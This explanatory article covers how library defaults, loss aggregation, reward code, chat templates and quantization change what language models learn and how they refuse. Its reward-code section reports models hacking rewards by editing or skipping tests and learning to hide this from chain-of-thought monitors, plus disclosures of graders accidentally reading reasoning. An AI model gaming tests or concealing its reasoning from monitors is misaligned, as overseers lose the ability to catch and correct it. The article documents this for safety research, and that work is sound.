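A developer who ran the same short GRPO script with successive versions of TRL would have trained with different objectives, because the defaults changed. The table gives the defaults at three points in time, taken from copies of the *GRPO Trainer* page.

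| Version of TRL | Aggregation | Drift penalty (β) | Scaling by group deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Per-sequence, no alternative | 0.04 | On, no setting to turn it off |
| Development version after 0.16.1 | Per-token, within each chip's batch | 0.04 | On |
| Development version after 1.6.0 | Per-token, across the whole batch | 0 | On |

The change to the aggregation rule was a response to a paper by Liu and colleagues, which the documentation cites. The intermediate default divided the loss by the number of tokens in each chip's own batch. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* noted that with one answer per chip, this is the same as the original GRPO loss. The default at the time was eight answers per chip, but a developer who lowered it to one because a large model left no room for more would have brought the length bias back through what looks like a memory setting.

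The current rule counts tokens across the whole accumulated batch, which should prevent this. But according to a note still in Hugging Face's list of recipes, with gradient accumulation the software divides by the number of tokens in each batch, not in the whole accumulated batch. The note may be out of date. Readers can check by comparing the gradients for the same answers with and without accumulation.

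Hugging Face lowered β, the weight on the drift penalty, from 0.04 to zero. The penalty measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Hugging Face says it made the change because several studies found the penalty unnecessary, and dropping it saves memory, as the software no longer has to load a second copy of the model. Liu and colleagues also left it out, and they explain when this is safe. A grader trained on people's preferences is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the model being trained close to such text. A rule that checks a math answer works on any text, so the penalty is less necessary.

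The new default therefore suits math and code better than training on human preferences. One of the examples for version 0.14.0 used a learned reward model, while the current quick-start example uses an accuracy check. Somebody who wrote a script from the old example, never set β, and later upgraded the library would have lost the penalty where it helps most. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, the developers deliberately spread the breaking changes for version 1.0 over earlier releases, which makes each upgrade easier but means no single release marks the change.

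Scaling by the group's standard deviation stayed on by default throughout, although the same documentation warns that it may bias training by difficulty. The recipe for reproducing Dr. GRPO in Hugging Face's list, from around version 1.10.0, sets the fixed-length rule and a β of zero but doesn't mention scaling. Unless that default has changed since version 1.6.0, a developer who copies the recipe removes one of the two biases and may not notice that the other remains. In verl, a rival library, Dr. GRPO takes separate settings for aggregation, the drift penalty and scaling, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

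The same method name can also mean different things in different libraries. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* gives the same defaults as TRL for aggregation and scaling. EasyDeL's *grpo config* does too, but keeps β at 0.04. In TRL, selecting "dapo" as the loss type changes only the aggregation rule. The other parts of DAPO need their own settings, and TRL doesn't support one of them. Readers of a paper that reports "we used GRPO with default settings" therefore can't tell what the model was trained to do unless the paper also gives the library and version.

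Even the examples can contain a reversed objective. The quick-start script for version 0.14.0 was supposed to reward answers close to 20 characters long, but it used the distance from 20 as the reward, so the answers furthest from the target scored highest. A later version added the missing minus sign.

### Length bias in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. It needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

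−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π the probability under the model being trained, π₀ the probability under the original model, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here β controls how strongly the training holds the model to the original.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and DPO doesn't divide it by length. Suppose the preferred answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer gains 5 and the rejected one gains 1, only because their lengths differ. With β = 0.1, the term inside the loss's sigmoid is then 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. If the preferred answer had been the short one, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.91.

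This matters because people, and models used in their place, often prefer longer answers, so the preferred answer in a dataset tends to be the longer one. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found that DPO exploited length in this way, and that adding a length term to the objective reduced this while keeping the improvement in quality. SimPO, a variant from the same year, divides each log-probability by the answer's length. In the example above, both answers would then gain 0.01, and the loss would not change.

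Averaging causes a bias in GRPO but helps to remove one in DPO. GRPO uses the sum to follow the gradient of a reward computed separately, while in DPO the sum itself serves as the reward, and a reward that grows with length favors long answers. A general rule such as "always average" or "never average" would therefore be wrong for one of them. Even with averaging, a DPO model can learn from the pairs to prefer long answers if the people who labeled the data liked them for their length.

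### Clipping in private training

A loss can also treat people unequally when the software limits how much each of them may contribute. Differentially private training does this to keep a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its data. The standard method computes a separate gradient, g, for each example and shrinks it if it exceeds a threshold C:

g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's size. The software then adds up the results and mixes in random noise in proportion to C.

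Clipping shrinks the large gradients from examples that the model gets badly wrong, but doesn't change the small gradients from examples it already handles well. The model is more likely to get an example badly wrong if the example comes from a group that is rare in the data or differs from the majority.

Suppose a single weight is trained on a batch of 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. Each person in group A pulls the weight up by 1, and each person in group B, whom the model serves worse, pulls it down by 9. Without clipping, the pulls cancel out (90 − 90 = 0) and the weight doesn't change. With clipping at C = 1, each person in group B pulls by only 1, so the total is 90 − 10 = 80 and the weight moves in group A's favor. The noise puts group B at a further disadvantage, because the same amount of noise obscures a weak signal more than a strong one.

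Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training lowered accuracy most for groups that were underrepresented or for which the model was already less accurate. For example, it widened the accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned faces in a classifier that guessed gender from photographs.

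Ordinary training also often clips gradients to prevent sudden jumps, and TRL's default threshold is 1.0. Unlike clipping each example separately, this doesn't change the balance between groups within a batch, because it shrinks the whole batch's gradient after the software has combined the examples.

Raising C means large gradients are clipped less, but it also increases the noise, so every setting involves a trade-off. A team can train with several values of C at the same privacy level and compare accuracy both overall and by group.

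## Reward code: what the grader can see

Loss aggregation determines how strongly training pushes on each token, and in reinforcement learning the grader's score determines the direction of that push. The grader can score only what the surrounding code passes to it, so a mistake in that code can change what a model learns even when the grader works correctly.

### How an output becomes a reward

During one attempt at a task (an episode, or trajectory), a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, may call tools such as a web browser, and writes a final answer. The training software stores these in separate fields of a record, or in one long string with markers around the reasoning. Code then picks out the parts the grader should receive. For a programming task, these could be the edited files, which a program tests. For an essay, they could be the question and the final answer, which go into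 a prompt for another language model along with scoring instructions.

It is easy to pass one field too many. A programmer might hand over the whole record because that takes less code, or the function that strips out the reasoning might look for a marker that a newer model no longer uses. The grader still returns sensible scores and training carries on. But the reward, which should have been

r(task, answer)

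is now

r(task, reasoning, answer)

Training changes the reasoning under both formulas, because it adjusts the probability of every token in the episode. The first formula reinforces a line of reasoning only for leading to better answers, while the second can also reinforce it for reading well.

The damage depends on the grader. A stray block of reasoning usually won't affect a program that runs unit tests (small automatic checks of whether code works), but anything in a language model's prompt may affect how it rates an answer. Suppose eight answers to a question are equally good, and the grader gives seven of them 8 out of 10 but gives the other a 7 because its reasoning includes the words "I'm mostly guessing here". Under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer of the eight. A method that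 doesn't rescale rewards would still penalize the model for admitting uncertainty, though less heavily.

### Why developers avoid scoring the reasoning

Developers want candid reasoning because it helps them catch reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the task or the grader. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two hacks that spread during the training of an OpenAI model. In one, the model quit the test program before all the tests had run, and in the other, it raised an error that made the software skip them. A monitor using GPT-4o, an older model, caught 60% of these hacks when it read only the model's actions and outputs. It caught 95% when it could also read the reasoning, with slightly more false alarms.

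The obvious next step is to add such a good detector to the reward, which Baker and colleagues tried with a less advanced model on programming tasks. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to, and they counted an episode as cheating if the code passed the edited tests and failed the originals. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests, while the other also had to avoid setting off a monitor that read its chain of thought.

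The second version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. The model discussed plausible fixes and which files to check in its reasoning, and then edited a test to make it pass.

The expected rewards explain why. Suppose a model can honestly solve a hard task 30% of the time and can always pass by tampering with the tests. Honest work earns 0.3 on average and tampering earns 1. If a monitor cancels the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions tampering, open tampering earns 0 and honest work still earns 0.3, but tampering that the reasoning doesn't mention still earns 1.

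The case for using the monitor anyway is that, early in training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalized one without cheating more. But when Baker and colleagues used the same monitor to reject suspicious solutions, the amount of cheating that got past it began to climb about a quarter of the way through training. They could see this only because they had built tasks where cheating was easy to detect by other means. On ordinary tasks, a developer would have no way of knowing when to stop penalizing the model.

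The hacks in this experiment were simple, and a model can edit a test file without planning it in writing. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) discusses the "necessity argument" that for some tasks the relevant information has to appear in the chain of thought. By that argument, penalties would mostly remove remarks the model didn't need to make. Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at complex hacks without readable reasoning.

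*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to put optimization pressure directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that some of their training had accidentally put direct pressure on their models' reasoning.

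### Anthropic's leak

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained on people's judgments and so are the graders most likely to react to how reasoning is worded. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

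This had happened before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that a separate error had exposed the chain of thought (CoT) in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by sampling what the graders received, or by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the score changed.

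Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, revised the figures. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning:

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

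The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, possibly because the new estimates count only episodes later used in training. These estimates are lower bounds, though, and Anthropic admits that it has more than once found another leak after believing it had removed nearly all of them. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring leakage below 0.1%.

According to thezvi's paraphrase of the August report, Anthropic now believes that the leak substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. The evidence is from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful to what actually drives its answers. If the paraphrase is accurate, the damage to monitorability is the most serious harm that any of the three companies has attributed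 to such a leak in a released model.

Redwood Research points out that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case, so protecting that readability had not been a top priority. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete picture. It makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview probably can't think at length about anything it leaves out of its reasoning. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on math problems, so on those problems it wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording.

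### Google's small training run

Google's case offers the most direct measurement, because the penalty targeted the shortcuts that the model's reasoning revealed. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any model Google released.

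Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The reasoning therefore probably also contained less about each hack it mentioned. A developer who tracked hacking by searching the reasoning for these terms would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

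Hacking-related mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer read the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The passage Cheng quotes does not give the comparison run's share of unmentioned hacks, so it is harder to say how much of the rise to 36.4% would have happened anyway.

### What OpenAI's tests rule out

OpenAI built a system to detect graders that read a model's chain of thought and ran it over past training runs. It found such graders in the training of several released models and published the results in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research saw an early draft and examined the evidence in *A review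 of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI compared the scores a grader gave with and without access to the reasoning. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two versions of the grader that couldn't read the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, using tests from its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and found it fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score. Finally, it cited experiments that deliberately used graders to put pressure on reasoning and found no change in the properties under study. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had.

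Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, and the reviewer says it removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. A small effect on something rare and important is still possible.

Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks the model down only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish. Its reasoning would otherwise stay the same, so the monitorability score would not change. The comparison of graders would also miss this. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice that the reasoning had changed 0.1% of scores, or even 1%.

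Whether such weak pressure could teach a model anything depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. In this example, the penalized trajectories would be 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. The review mistakenly gives 150 in a million, which would be right for a grader whose score changes 1% of the time. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At the review's rate, 1.5 billion of those tokens would be in penalized trajectories, which could be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. The corrected rate gives 150 million tokens, so the worry is correspondingly weaker.

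OpenAI's experiments partly answer this, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A model might take much more or less time to stop mentioning a rare motive than to change how confident it sounds. Redwood Research suggested repeating the experiments with properties closer to mentioning a rare motive. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the fault had taught these models to suppress signs of misaligned goals.

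Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning something harmful, because the model would need to reason about the plan. But researchers would lose early evidence that something was wrong. The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, which added answers to the reviewer's most important questions but didn't share the evidence for some of its statements. The reviewer says the post is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company would select favorable results.

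Anthropic's and OpenAI's results don't necessarily conflict. The share of exposed episodes is a poor measure of how much each grader's scores depended on the reasoning, and OpenAI measured that dependence and found it small. Google's run penalized the behavior that the reasoning disclosed, so a strong effect there is unsurprising.

### Pressures that remain when the leak is fixed

A model's reasoning can be of little use to a monitor even if the developer hides it from every grader. Redwood Research thinks two other causes of this problem may well matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

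If an older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a newer model trained on its transcripts may pick up the habit, and fixing the reward code won't undo that. Choosing which transcripts to train on can add to the effect. Anthropic notes that filters that could see the reasoning had screened some of the older models' transcripts used to fine-tune Mythos Preview.

The other is spillover from the answer to the reasoning. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to sound polite and confident in its answers may start to sound that way in its reasoning. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover contributes more to this than the accidental leaks do. Redwood hasn't tested this by training a model without the spillover.

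Baker and colleagues list subtler pressures. If engineers fix only the flawed tasks that a reasoning monitor flags, the hacks that remain are the ones that don't appear in the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues had not found evidence that their own bug fixing had this effect. If users see a summary of the reasoning and choose between two responses, their choices reward reasoning that summarizes well. A length penalty, which a company might add just to save money, could push some of the thinking out of the text.

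Reinforcement learning might distort reasoning even without any of these. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, interviewed in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, cites work on models whose rewards conflict with their stated values. The greater the conflict, the more the models rationalized in their reasoning and the better they fooled monitors. Schoen considers messy, jargon-filled reasoning a better sign than elegant reasoning because it suggests that less pressure has smoothed it.

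Nobody has yet compared the size of all these effects in one model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more or less common. This is close to what is needed to resolve the dispute over GPT-5.4 Thinking. For now, a team can at least measure whether a model can control what its reasoning reveals. Korbak and colleagues found this ability low enough that it was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lot of it, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

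### Reversed signs, wrong weights and missing examples

A sign error, like passing the wrong field, can make correct judgments produce the wrong training. In the best-known older case, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on people's ratings of its text. While reorganizing the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out when it had finished.

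The raters did their job throughout, and the more consistently they marked explicit text down, the more clearly the reversed reward favored it. The missing minus sign in TRL's example script (see the previous section) had a similar effect on answer length. Faults like these are easy to spot once somebody reads the output, but a sign error in one of twenty reward terms would be much harder to see.

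Anthropic had a related fault in 2026 in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example transcripts. In one dataset, according to a company account quoted by thezvi, the assistant has already done something wrong and then reports it. The model was meant to learn only from the report, but a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so it also learned to imitate the bad behavior. It became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to go along with harmful text inserted at the start of its reply. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training the version that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a point before the faulty data.

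Claude Opus 4's omitted dataset, described in the first section, was a different sort of failure. The problem was that the fine-tuning contained no examples of harmful system prompts, not that a reward had the wrong sign or an example had the wrong weight, so the loss could look normal.

Anthropic has since repeated the opposite mistake, described in the first section, of training on transcripts that should have been excluded. In the August 2026 report, as thezvi quotes it, the company says that transcripts from its old experiment had again entered the training data of later models. Copies of the files lacked the marker strings that filters use to exclude them, and the filters were also misconfigured, which went unnoticed for several generations of models. Anthropic found the problem while investigating a recent model's odd behavior.

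## Chat templates, numerical precision and serving software

The same weights can behave differently depending on the software that formats their input, the number of bits that store each weight, and the method for picking the next token.

### One message, before and after

A language model continues text, so a conversation has to become text before the model can reply. A chat template does this by wrapping fixed wording and special tokens around each message. The table shows a question before and after software applies the template of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model discussed in the section on loss functions.

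| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The user types | What is 7 × 8? |
| The model receives | A paragraph explaining that an assistant reasons between one pair of tags and answers between another, then the label "User", then "What is 7 × 8?", then the label "Assistant" and a tag that opens the reasoning |

Other models learned other formats. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, for example, expects one marker before the user's message and another after it. A wrong template causes no error, because the result is still text that the model can continue.

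Liu and colleagues, cited earlier on GRPO's length bias, measured how much the template can affect scores. They tested two of Alibaba's math models on five benchmarks in four formats, always selecting the most probable token. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
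| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

(The published row behind the 38.2 lists a score of 0.2 on one benchmark. The average only works if that means 20.0.)

The larger model had the same weights in the first row and the last, so it did not lose mathematical knowledge between them. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. They suspect that the pairs were included as plain text, with each question followed directly by its answer, so a question without a template would most resemble what the model learned from. They didn't have the training data to check this. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer a question when it came with a suitable template.

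This can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. A team that starts from the 7-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek's template will record a baseline of zero. Training could then raise the score to 38 without teaching the model any mathematics it couldn't already do with the template removed.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own material, and the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if nothing in that material is harmful. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that the template strongly affects whether this happens.

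The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, then sent it 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Of the two templates, the plain one contained only the markers around the user's message, and the other added Meta's recommended safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. Results for the fine-tuned model are averages of three runs.

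| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Math accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.08% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.08% |

Developers usually keep the template the same throughout, which normally helps a model do its task. Here that was less safe, and a model trained with the safety prompt ended up worse than one that never had it. This is probably because the model learns to comply in whatever format it trains on, so it keeps more of its earlier behavior in an unfamiliar format. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterward lowered math accuracy by about three points.

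Adding examples of refusals to the training data also cut harmful replies almost to zero on requests written in the same style as the examples, but it didn't protect the model against requests in other styles.

The optimizer's settings matter too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions. They used larger batches and more gradient accumulation, which both average each update over more examples, and a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller. They trained for more epochs to make up for the slower learning.

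| Measure | Settings | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (3B) | Phi-3 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, direct requests | Ordinary | 16.0% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| | Tuned | 4.6% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Harmful replies, harder requests | Ordinary | 57.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| | Tuned | 48.9% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Score on harmless requests | Ordinary | 80.5% | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| | Tuned | 74.8% | 80.0% | 77.6% |

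The paper's main result is the fall from 16% to about 5%, but most of the harm on harder requests remained. Every model also did worse on harmless requests, so part of the improvement may be a general reluctance to help. The 16% and 5% figures come from a search for standard refusal phrases, which can misclassify a reply that apologizes and then complies.

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights:

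average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

This cut harmful replies to direct requests to between 1.5% and 3.1% in the three models, with little loss on harmless requests except in Phi-3. But with η at 0.25, one of the reported values, the original weights would count for only 0.1% of the average after five steps, too little to preserve much of the original model. The code may therefore do something other than what the formula describes, and anyone copying the method should read it first.

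### Is the loss of safety inherent?

Some of the loss of safety clearly comes from the settings, because changing them on the same data removed most of the harmful replies to direct requests. The data also matter. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless dataset, the model gave no harmful replies to direct requests, so fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce safety.

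Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the content of the data from the process of training. They used a batch size of 64, a low learning rate and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Harmful replies still rose substantially in every combination of two models and two datasets. When they kept the questions but had the Llama model write the answers itself, training on those answers did far less damage. The process was the same, so the unfamiliar answers must have caused most of the harm. (The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions without that training, which would have had less safety to lose.)

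In the same study, one model trained with identical data and settings complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed.

Some loss may also be unavoidable in theory. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much safety a model can keep as it gains a new capability. Such limits may well exist, but that doesn't mean ordinary settings come close to them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills while learning new ones.

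### Storing weights in fewer bits

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization stores it in fewer, most often 8 or 4, so that the model fits on a cheaper chip. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard formula, which divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds to a whole number:

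stored number = round(w / s), where s = max|w| / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

Here N is the number of bits, and multiplying the stored number by s recovers an approximate weight. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, then s is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 is recovered as 0.3. If the set also contains a weight of 7.0, s rises to 1 and the 0.34 is recovered as 0. To limit this error, the software splits the weights into groups of perhaps 64 or 128 and gives each group its own scale.

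Popular tools differ in how they round. AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model to find which errors matter most. The bitsandbytes library needs no sample text. GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, comes in many variants, some of which also use sample text.

Marie and Fujita tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages, scoring the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Compressing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 4 bits with bitsandbytes lowered its score for translation into English by 0.3 points for French and 1.5 for Japanese, but by 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. Larger models usually lost less than a point, though a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 6.2 points on Zulu. The researchers warn that COMET points don't mean quite the same thing in every language, so these losses can only be compared roughly.

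The tool also mattered. The smallest model lost 5.4 points going from English to Bengali with AWQ, and 1.6 with GGUF. The language of the sample text made almost no difference at 4 bits and some at 2 bits. That fits *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), which found that one family of GGUF formats did not disproportionately harm performance in other languages.

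More recent models also lose accuracy unevenly across languages, and the language alone does not predict the size of the loss. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, compressed two sizes each of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 4 bits and gave them ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi. In Russian, the smaller Qwen fell from 23.6% to 7.5%, while the larger one gained 1.6 points. Guessing would score 10%, so the smaller Qwen's result suggests that it often stopped giving valid answers after compression.

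Some of the poor performance that Soualhi describes as collapse under quantization existed before it, since the larger Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi even when unquantized. Soualhi also reports that larger models lost less on average (4.1 points against 5.8), but this holds only for Qwen. The larger Gemma model lost 5.9 points, while the smaller one lost 3.3.

### Refusals after quantization

Compressing a model can make it less safe without noticeably reducing its general quality. Teams usually check the quality and assume that safety has held up too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68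 points.

Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. A common 4-bit GGUF variant, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than three points, with refusals judged by another model. GGUF files usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ builds, so differences in chat templates or other serving settings could explain part of the contrast.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, held more of these factors constant and found effects in both directions. On one set of harmful requests, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. On another set, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so the drop isn't a clear gain in safety. A third model showed no significant change.

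To test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights and measured again. The shuffled errors moved refusals up or down by a few points and averaged near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them roughly halved it. So the effect came from the particular errors that one tool made on one model. At half size, the errors barely changed how well Llama predicted text, yet it complied 5.8 points less often, so the change would not have shown up in a perplexity check.

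This helps explain why *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls earlier studies of quantization and safety inconclusive. The number of bits doesn't determine the outcome, so a team has to test the exact file it plans to ship. The choice of model can matter more than quantization. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a larger difference than any caused by quantization.

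Serving software can also compress its cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. This leaves the weights alone and looks like a memory setting. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusal rates on 320 harmful requests:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
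| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

A small change in the overall refusal rates in this table can hide larger changes in which requests a model refuses. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, or about 7 requests out of 320, but the model began to comply with about 23 requests that it had refused before and to refuse about 16 others.

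### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, serving software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. On hosted services it often doesn't, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

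A chip adds up thousands of products to compute each token's probability, and the order in which it adds them can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. Changing the order can change the rounding, which slightly alters the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is most probable, and all the text after that token may then be different.

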